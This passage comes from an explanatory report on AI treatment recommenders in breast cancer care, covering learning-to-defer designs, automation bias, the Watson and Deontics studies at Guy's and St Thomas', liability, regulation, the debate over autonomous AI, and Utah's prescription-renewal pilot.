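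More recent screening studies mostly use a simpler trigger: disagreement between the AI and a human. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 mammograms, the AI replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first, and a second human reads the rest. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes live use of a more cautious arrangement, in which human readers decide without seeing the AI's output. If they decide not to recall a woman but the AI recommends recall, two or three senior readers review her mammogram with the suspicious area marked.

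The first arrangement saves time but leaves false confirmation undetected, while the second takes extra time to look for missed cancers. Roy, Sossavi and Molière find in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that using AI to sort mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload, but that replacing the second reader with AI may just move the work to arbitration.

### Why treatment is harder

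Developers can often get the right answer for a past mammogram from a biopsy, but most treatment decisions have no such test.

Antibiotics are a helpful exception, because a laboratory can test the same bacteria against several drugs. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) adds "defer" to the list of antibiotics a system can choose. Deferring scores the same as the doctor's own choice plus a bonus, so the system keeps a case only when its predicted advantage over the doctor is larger than the bonus. This is equivalent to a negative c in the formula above. As the bonus rose, the system decided fewer cases, but its advantage over doctors in those cases grew because it had learned to act where doctors did worst.

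Without such tests, a system has to estimate each treatment's effect, and the estimate may be very wrong. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes making no recommendation if the plausible range for the effect includes zero. The range widens if there are few similar patients, if nearly all of them received the same treatment, or if an unrecorded factor might have influenced both treatment and outcome. When the researchers hid one such factor from their data, errors fell as the system withheld more recommendations.

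Suppose the system estimates that chemotherapy would lower the 66-year-old woman's risk of relapse by between one and five percentage points. That range excludes zero, so the system would recommend the treatment. But if she would accept the side effects only for a reduction of at least two points, the estimate does not settle her choice, and her oncologist should discuss it with her. The system should therefore use her threshold as the cut-off instead of zero. This rule also considers only the system's uncertainty, and the clinicians may know no more about the effect than the system does. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) goes further by combining learning to defer with limits on how much an unrecorded factor could have distorted the data.

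When treatment has several stages, the system must also decide when to hand over. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares handing over now with handing over one step later. The system hands over now if the probability that waiting would worsen the result by more than the cost of the expert's time exceeds a safety threshold. A patient deteriorating during chemotherapy might need an immediate handover, because she could be too ill for surgery by the next cycle.

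If researchers instead treat the board's decision as the right answer, h is 1 for every patient by definition, and the only reason for the system to keep a case is to save the board's time.

### What clinicians do with a case they are handed

Simulations of selective deferral usually assume that clinicians decide a handed-over case as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians and written cases of sudden breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition had a standard treatment. Every clinician first decided three cases without AI. In six more, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The results below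 are for conditions where the AI was wrong, plus a few where it was right but the researchers withheld its prediction to imitate an imperfect system.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they left out | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

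Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, although the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. The share of needed treatments left out was two percentage points higher with AI than without it among clinicians who had used decision support before, and 13 points higher among the others. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

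The problem may be worse in practice than these results suggest, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose what to hide, and a working system without them would let more errors through. It may also be smaller, because everyone did the cases without AI first and tiredness may have contributed to the later omissions.

The result matters for the formula because h has to be the clinicians' accuracy after the system hands over. The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. If it is real, though, a system whose developers had set h at 62% would hand over a case it had a 58% chance of getting right to clinicians who had a 55% chance, and the patient would be worse off.

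A more informative message might help. Starke and colleagues suggest that systems mark a "scope boundary" when a recommendation depends on something only the patient can supply. If a system reported that it had no estimate for pneumonia because the X-ray was missing, the message would be harder to mistake for a negative result. No participant in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw a reason of this kind.

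### Watson as a filter at Guy's and St Thomas'

NHS England guidance from 2020 allows hospitals to leave simpler cancer cases out of the board's discussion if a suitable person or small group has checked that a recognised standard of care covers them. Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' in London worked with IBM staff to explore whether Watson for Oncology could help sort the cases.

*Augmentation of a minimal multidisciplinary tumor board with clinical decision support* (Ruta, Preininger and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first 63 cases, all breast cancers that had not spread to distant organs. Two teams, each with one oncologist and one surgeon, planned treatment without knowing each other's decisions or the full board's. They then saw Watson's options and could revise their plans. The four clinicians settled the disputed cases together, and their joint decision became the reference standard.

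Watson's options included the panel's overall plan in 93.7% of cases, compared with 92.1% for the two-person teams and 87.3% for the board's original decisions. Watson's lead over the teams was one patient out of 63. The panel applied current practice to cases the board had decided in 2017 and 2018, so the board's lower score does not show that it chose badly. On drug treatment, Watson's options matched the panel's choice in only 70.2% of cases. This rose to 91.5% after the researchers allowed for British use of the drug carboplatin and for drugs not approved by NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS. No patient skipped a meeting in this study.

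In *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* (2023), Martin, Ruta and colleagues extended the work to 213 cases and built a rule for which patients could skip the board. Watson would handle the overall plan for all stage 1 cancers, and for stage 2 or 3 cancers in women under 50 whose tumours were either HER2-positive or negative for both HER2 and oestrogen receptors. The 66-year-old woman would still go to the board, because her affected lymph node makes her cancer stage 2 and she is over 50.

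The rule sent 40% of patients to Watson, and Watson's plan matched the panel's for all of them. But the researchers tested the rule on random halves of the same patients they had built it from, so a perfect result was almost guaranteed. Even if the rule had produced no mismatches in about 86 new patients, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 3% or 4%. Watson was also of little use as an adviser, since seeing its options changed one team's decision in one case and the other's in three.

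In *Breast Cancer Decision Support*, Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues (2024) tested Deontics, a system that applies written guidelines, on the same patients' cases. The clinicians wrote a new rule by hand, under which 165 of 208 patients could skip the board. Deontics matched the panel for 163 of those 165. The comparison was again retrospective, and Deontics' chief medical officer co-wrote the paper, but Guy's was planning to use the system for breast and prostate patients.

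A hospital could also keep patients with simpler cases on the list and discuss them faster. In *Time Implications of an Oncology Intelligence Platform vs Standard Practice*, Tan, Cook and colleagues (2025) found that software cut the time spent discussing simple cases by 40% in a simulated breast meeting at one UK centre. Shorter discussions save less time than skipping these patients, but they still give members a chance to notice something odd.

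### Which overrides should change the system

If developers treat clinicians' overrides as correct answers and retrain a recommender on them, it may learn the clinicians' mistakes. In the earlier invented example with independent errors, the recommender was right in 135 of its 220 disagreements with the board. If the board overrode it every time, most of the overrides used for retraining would be wrong.

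So somebody has to sort the overrides first.

| Reason for the override | Example | What should change | Training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | A Hamburg form recorded a spread that the patient did not have | The patient's record | Only after correction |
| Outdated guidance | The Guy's panel revised its plans in 2023, but Watson's dated from 2020 | The guidelines or trials the system uses | Yes, once someone has updated the old answers too |
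| Local constraint | Watson listed drugs that NICE had not approved | A local filter on the options | No |
| Unfamiliar patient | Deontics' guidance did not cover recurrent cancers | The hand-over rule first, then perhaps the model | Yes, with enough checked cases |
| Clinicians' mistake | Doctors misread information in 10% of their logged differences with CSCO AI | The patient's plan | Not as a correction |

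A reviewer who was not involved in the decision should check the file as well as the clinician's explanation, because a doctor who has misread a scan will not record the override as a mistake. Overrides that reflect what a patient wanted belong in none of these rows, and the system should not learn from them that the treatment works less well.

A filter handles local constraints better because they can change overnight. If a model learns from hundreds of overrides that doctors avoid a drug, it may keep ranking the drug low after NICE approves it, whereas a hospital can remove a filter the same day.

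It can be hard to distinguish a local constraint from a medical disagreement. Martin and colleagues found four differences between Watson's advice and practice at Guy's, and reclassified the affected cases as agreement, which raised concordance on specific treatments from 70% to 89%. But 22 of the 36 affected cases concerned whether women with one type of breast cancer should have carboplatin before surgery. A drug's price may differ between London and New York, but whether it helps is a question for trials. Calling the difference local practice assumes that Guy's was entitled to follow its own practice, but doesn't show that the practice was right.

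### Retraining on decisions the system influenced

A system can also appear to improve because clinicians start following it. Suppose the same board now sees the recommender's advice and accepts it in a random half of the 220 disagreements.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Before the board sees the advice | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender right | 900 | 900 |
| Board's final decision right | 850 | 875 |
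| Board and recommender agree | 780 | 890 |
| Both wrong | 15 | about 58 |

Concordance rises from 78% to 89%, although the recommender has not changed. The board does slightly better, but it and the recommender now share almost four times as many mistakes.

If developers then retrain the recommender on the board's final decisions, those shared mistakes count as correct answers. Before the board saw the advice, its decisions contradicted 85 of the recommender's 100 errors. Now they contradict only about 42, so the retraining data contain about half as many corrections.

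One safeguard is to train and test only on verdicts that the board recorded before seeing the advice. Another is to switch the system off for a random sample of patients. It must be completely off, because Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that even telling clinicians that the system has no recommendation can change what they do. Members who have worked with a recommender for years may have picked up its tendencies, so neither safeguard is perfect. Patients' outcomes are a better check where they are available and comparable.

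### Unfamiliar patients, ageing advice and new versions

A model may assign high confidence to an answer about a patient unlike any in its training data, so its confidence score is a poor guide to whether it should hand over the case. A list of exclusions is a simple first check. The Guy's researchers excluded recurrent cancers, men, cancers in both breasts and several rare types. Yet Khanbhai and colleagues attribute three of Deontics' errors to recurrences, so some were evidently included. The software itself needs to check the patient's record for exclusions, and to hand over the case if the relevant entry is missing.

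Results by subgroup can reveal less obvious gaps. In Martin and colleagues' study, 18 of the 213 women had lobular cancer, which starts in the milk-producing glands. Even after the local corrections, these 18 women accounted for 6 of the 16 cases in which Watson's overall plan differed from the panel's. Eighteen patients are too few for firm conclusions, but enough to justify sending lobular cancers to the board until there is more evidence.

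Advice can also go out of date while the software stays the same. Khanbhai and colleagues report that Watson matched the panel for only 130 of the 165 patients who could skip the board, leaving 35 mismatches. Martin and colleagues had found only 16 among all 213 patients, or 31 before the local corrections. Unless one of the papers contains an error, the panel's plans must have changed in between. Khanbhai and colleagues confirm that the panel updated its plans in 2023, while Watson's advice dated from 2020. If that explains most of the difference, three years were enough to make Watson unsafe as a filter. The age gap also makes the comparison with Deontics unfair, because Deontics had the 2023 guidelines.

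A hospital could watch for such a decline by having an outside panel judge 30 random cases a month. Suppose the panel normally rejects 10% of the system's plans, and the hospital investigates whenever the panel rejects seven or more of the 30. If the true rate doubled to 20%, the hospital would have a 39% chance of noticing in the first month and a 78% chance within three. If the rate stayed at 10%, it would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm each year. A new guideline or drug should trigger an immediate review.

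With language models, the change can be sudden, because a supplier may replace the model behind a product. The new version may be better on average but give worse advice on some cancers. Before switching, a hospital could run both versions on a fixed set of past cases and have clinicians examine every change. It should run each version several times, because some changes will be ordinary variation between runs, as in the Brandenburg study. It should also retest the hand-over rule. If the old version was right in 90% of the cases where it reported 90% confidence and the new one is right in only 80%, a recommender using the same threshold will keep cases that should go to the board.

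### Who may suspend or update it

Any clinician should be able to set a recommendation aside for her own patient. Suspending the system for everyone is a bigger step but may be urgent, so it seems sensible to let one named senior clinician do it alone and explain afterwards. Restarting or updating the system can wait for a decision by a group, within the limits regulators set. The group should include someone from outside the supplier, because the supplier has the technical knowledge but also an interest in the result.

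At Guy's, the people who found the four differences could not correct Watson because they had no way to retrain it within the study. Martin and colleagues doubt that retraining such a system for every country or region would be commercially viable. Khanbhai and colleagues argue that guideline-based systems are easier to maintain, since staff can enter a new recommendation without programming. That is an advantage, but it also makes mistakes easier to enter, so a second person should check each change against the stored cases.

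A hospital can suspend a system safely only if its clinicians can take the work back. Martin and colleagues estimated that their rule would reduce the load on the breast boards at Guy's by about 30%. For a meeting of 70 patients, suspending the rule would return 21 to the list, adding about 40 minutes of discussion at two minutes each. A supplier can also force clinicians to take the work back by discontinuing a system, as IBM did with Watson for Oncology.

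## Responsibility, liability and the final decision

Under selective deferral, the recommender makes the final decision in any case it doesn't pass to a clinician. Even if the recommender had a better record than the 66-year-old woman's tumour board, that alone wouldn't entitle it to decide whether she has chemotherapy. Whoever decides has to give her reasons, obtain her consent and answer to her if the treatment goes badly.

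### Answering to the patient

Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians owe patients an explanation of why they chose a treatment, and that accountability depends on being able to give one. They also point out that responsibility falls unevenly on clinicians and AI systems. If chemotherapy damages the woman's heart, she can ask her oncologist to explain, complain to a regulator or sue. A program has no licence that a regulator could revoke and no money to compensate her.

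Somebody must answer for each treatment decision, but it doesn't follow that a clinician must approve every one. A company or hospital can also answer for its software by explaining how it tested the system, compensating the patient and withdrawing the product. Implanted defibrillators already give a shock when they detect a dangerous heart rhythm, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, without a clinician approving each shock or dose. In both cases, a clinician chose the device with the patient and set its limits.

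A company would find it much harder to discuss with the woman whether a slightly lower risk of relapse is worth months of side effects. The case for involving a clinician in the final decision is therefore strongest where the choice depends on what the patient values, and weaker where the task is to adjust a dose towards an agreed target.

### Responsibility for what clinicians cannot check

A clinician who keeps the final decision may have to answer for an error she had little chance of catching. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who relays a question from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford. She asks whether it is fair that the physician is the one who gets sued when a system that was right the last 20 times goes badly wrong.

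A system that is wrong one time in ten has about a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, so such a run is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Busy doctors will probably start to trust the system well before the twentieth answer, and a hospital that knows this shouldn't rely on their vigilance as its main safeguard.

Two experiments on diagnosis suggest that training and explanations do not reliably stop wrong AI suggestions from misleading clinicians. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half could consult accurate suggestions on six written cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions. The first group scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning,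 and the second 73.3%. In an American study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

The Lahore physicians had a way to catch at least one of the errors, because the AI cited an electromyogram that was not in the case file. If an AI wrongly estimated how much chemotherapy would help, clinicians might find no such discrepancy.

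It seems fair to divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. An oncologist can read the file, notice that the recommender has no record of the patient's heart failure, and ask what the patient wants. The hospital chooses the system, tests it locally and decides how much time clinicians have to check its advice. Only the developer can find many of the faults inside the model, so it should be responsible for those and for failing to disclose known limits.

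Contracts may change how liability is divided. Gallagher (2026) reports in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* that the oncologist Johnetta Blakely told an oncology conference that she should be responsible for any order with her name on it. At the same conference, Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, a network of cancer practices, said that a recent contract with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor, and that such terms would shift risk to practices. A patient who never signed the contract could normally still try to sue the vendor. But the practice might be unable to recover from the vendor any compensation it had paid her, even if the fault was in the software.

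### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical software that recommends treatment. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. The article does not specify when a clinician should override a recommendation or require her to approve every one.

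These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In the US, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a recommender as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt only if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this condition. An opaque recommender would not meet it, so its maker would have to meet the requirements for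 medical devices. Clinicians may then use the recommender even though they cannot review its reasoning.

Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the FDA, in a discussion paper from August 2026, considers assessing devices based on generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. That would suit a system that advises on many kinds of patient, though physicians' exams test knowledge more easily than treatment results.

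State laws on clinical AI differ. Since 2025, Illinois has prohibited therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the resulting records and tell patients they are using it. Utah is more permissive. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that Utah's AI law requires disclosure to consumers, clarifies who is liable and lets the state relax some rules for approved trials.

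Two influential bodies support human control, but their guidance is not legally binding. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health recommends that people remain in control of medical decisions. In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that makes physicians responsible for "navigating uncertainty, balancing competing risks" and for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals (quoted in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

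An oncologist could comply with all of these rules and still override a recommender that is usually right when they disagree.

### Liability in four cases

In a typical negligence claim, a patient must show that her doctor fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and that this harmed her. The table shows how that test applies to a clinician who receives a recommendation. The details vary between countries, and courts have had few chances to apply the test in cases involving treatment recommenders.

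| Clinician's response | Advice | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Right | A claim is unlikely. If the treatment was unusual and had a serious side effect, the clinician may still have to justify it. |
| Followed | Wrong | The patient may come to harm. The clinician is safer if the advice matched standard care, and "the computer recommended it" is a weak defence if it did not. |
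| Rejected | Right | The patient may come to harm, and her lawyer can point to the correct advice in the record. Standard care is again the best defence. |
| Rejected | Wrong | The patient avoids the harm, so there is usually nothing to claim for. Often nobody learns that the clinician was right. |

Standard care protects the clinician in both cases where the patient comes to harm. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this protection encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned, which wastes much of its value.

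An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the recommender proposes an unusual treatment, the board plans standard care, and the recommender is right in 61% of such disagreements, as in the earlier example with independent errors. Suppose also that patients harmed by the wrong choice win damages in 5% of cases after standard care and in 30% after the unusual treatment.

- If the oncologist gives standard care, her chance of losing a claim is 0.61 × 5%, or about 3%.
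- If she follows the recommender, it is 0.39 × 30%, or about 12%.

An oncologist who thought only about lawsuits would choose standard care, even though it is the worse treatment more often than not. On these figures, following the recommender would be legally safer for her only if it were right in more than 86% of disagreements. Fear of liability can also favour following the recommender. If it proposes standard chemotherapy and the board wants to spare a frail patient, the board has to defend its plan.

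#### How mock jurors respond

Jurors may be less attached to standard care than the 5% and 30% figures suggest. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants judged physicians who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care did not protect physicians in the same way.

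A doctor who follows unusual advice may face less legal risk than Price, Gerke and Cohen feared. But the participants read a short scenario alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and many claims end in settlements that depend on what lawyers expect.

An experiment on diagnosis tested how people judge a clinician who rejects correct advice. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 73% when an AI system had found the bleed, and 50% when the system had missed it too. When participants also learned that half of the system's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient after the AI had found the bleed fell from 73% to about 49%.

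This could make doctors reluctant to reject any warning, including false ones. Telling the court how often the recommender is wrong seems to help, which gives hospitals another reason to measure it. The effect might be weaker for treatment decisions. A scan can show later that the bleed was there, but the patient's lawyer would struggle to prove that the rejected drug would have worked.

### How responsibility is shared within a board

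Because a tumour board only advises, the treating clinician has most of the visible responsibility, although she depends on a radiologist's reading of the scans and a surgeon's view of whether an operation is possible. Each member should answer for what they contributed within their own field. A treating oncologist is hardly to blame for relying on a scan that the radiologist misread, but she would be to blame if she learned after the meeting that the patient had heart failure and went ahead with the treatment without telling anyone.

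A recommender can make the division of responsibility within the board less clear. Suppose the board accepts a proposal for chemotherapy that no member had suggested. The surgeon may assume that the oncologist checked it, while the oncologist may take the others' silence as approval. The board could avoid this by naming one member who adopts the recommendation and is ready to defend it. This would not improve the board's collective judgment, but it would give the patient someone to ask. The hospital should be responsible for the arrangement itself, including whether members had enough time.

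### The case for removing clinicians from some decisions

In August 2026, the bioethicist and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA*. They predict that by 2030 AI working alone will probably be ready for some, and maybe many, of medicine's cognitive tasks, which include prescribing treatment. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who check its work will make care worse.

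Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. This would be true of a doctor who catches half of a system's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. If the system is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, she corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 18, but if it is right for 990, she corrects 5 and introduces about 20.

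The argument therefore depends on the system's accuracy and on how selectively the doctor overrules it. If she wrongly overruled only 0.2% of the correct answers in the second case, she would introduce two mistakes and still improve care.

#### The evidence they cite

Much of their evidence is about diagnosis or taking a history. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies:

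- Across 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians.
- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
- In a randomised trial published in 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Those with standard care took more than 56.

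The insulin trial is the best of these for treatment decisions, because it involved real patients and measured an outcome that matters to them. But adjusting insulin is unusually easy to automate. Unlike with chemotherapy after breast surgery, clinicians agree on the target, can tell from blood sugar within days whether a dose was right, and can correct it with the next dose.

They also cite the 106 experiments on combining people and AI, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler add a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse.

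That result is closer to ordinary practice, but physicians with access to the advice may not have read it. If many never did, the study mostly compares AI with physicians working alone.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler rightly argue that AI should be compared with doctors as they are. They cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were taking drugs that the American Geriatrics Society lists as inappropriate for them. That is a serious failure of human prescribing, but a simple alert based on the list could address part of it while leaving the decision to doctors.

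#### Whose interests are at stake

Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that Curai would benefit directly from looser rules on human oversight.

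These large interests are a good reason to check how the four selected and described their studies, but they don't refute the argument. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he finds the central claim plausible. Physicians have an interest too, since their work and income are at stake. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey measures what physicians would accept, which matters for adoption, but not whether patients would do better.

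#### The strongest replies

The most persuasive reply is that better performance on a task may not lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main outcome. The AI assisted clinicians, so the trial is not direct evidence about AI working alone, but it does show why scoring treatment plans cannot substitute for measuring patients' outcomes.

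John Whyte, who heads the AMA, also objects that many of the studies were unblinded simulations. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he points to research in which most people failed to communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer a similar objection from Wachter by criticizing an Oxford study in which laypeople described someone else's case to the AI. They argue that a patient with the worst headache of her life would have said so. This criticism is fair, but the AMIE results they offer in response come from actors, who have a script and are not frightened or confused.

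Wachter agrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler that AI will often do better than doctors when somebody has already assembled the facts, and that doctors can make the results worse by intervening. But he thinks they undervalue what else doctors do for patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doctors involved leads to avoidable deaths, and compare it to letting people drive cars that would be safer driving themselves. But unlike car crashes, deaths that a different cancer treatment would have prevented can't be counted without the kind of trial that treatment recommenders still lack.

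Emanuel accepts that more real-world studies are needed, and says unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment are hindering them. If so, the next step is a limited trial in which a regulator decides in advance who is responsible and when the trial should stop.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has a similar arrangement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* explains that the system reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The system covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables.

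Early press reports described this as happening without physicians, but the state's account is different. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. A clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it.
3. The system renews prescriptions itself, and clinicians check a random sample.

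In April 2026, the pilot was still in the first phase, so the system was not yet deciding alone. It is not allowed to start new treatments or change existing ones, and it must pass complex cases to a physician.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the third phase removes the physician. The state's better answer is that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or remotely.

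There is little evidence so far. Doctronic reported that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but that figure measures agreement on a different task from the pilot's. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Disagreements between the system and clinicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

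According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Even if none of the 250 contained a serious error, such errors could still occur in up to about 1.2% of renewals. Random checks in the third phase would therefore have to continue for a long time.

For the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system, and injured patients keep their right to sue. Patients must be told that they are dealing with AI before it handles their request, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician.

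Missing information remains a weakness. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should be required to have access to a patient's existing health record. Without the record, the system depends heavily on what the patient remembers to mention, and the patient may not know that a new heart problem matters.

By October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) had reported further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. If the woman in the opening example takes hormone-blocking tablets for several years, such a scheme might eventually handle the renewals, with a company answerable for mistakes and a doctor seeing her at intervals. The decision about whether she should have chemotherapy first is much harder to hand over, because chemotherapy would be a new treatment,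 she cannot undo its effects, and the choice depends on how she weighs them.
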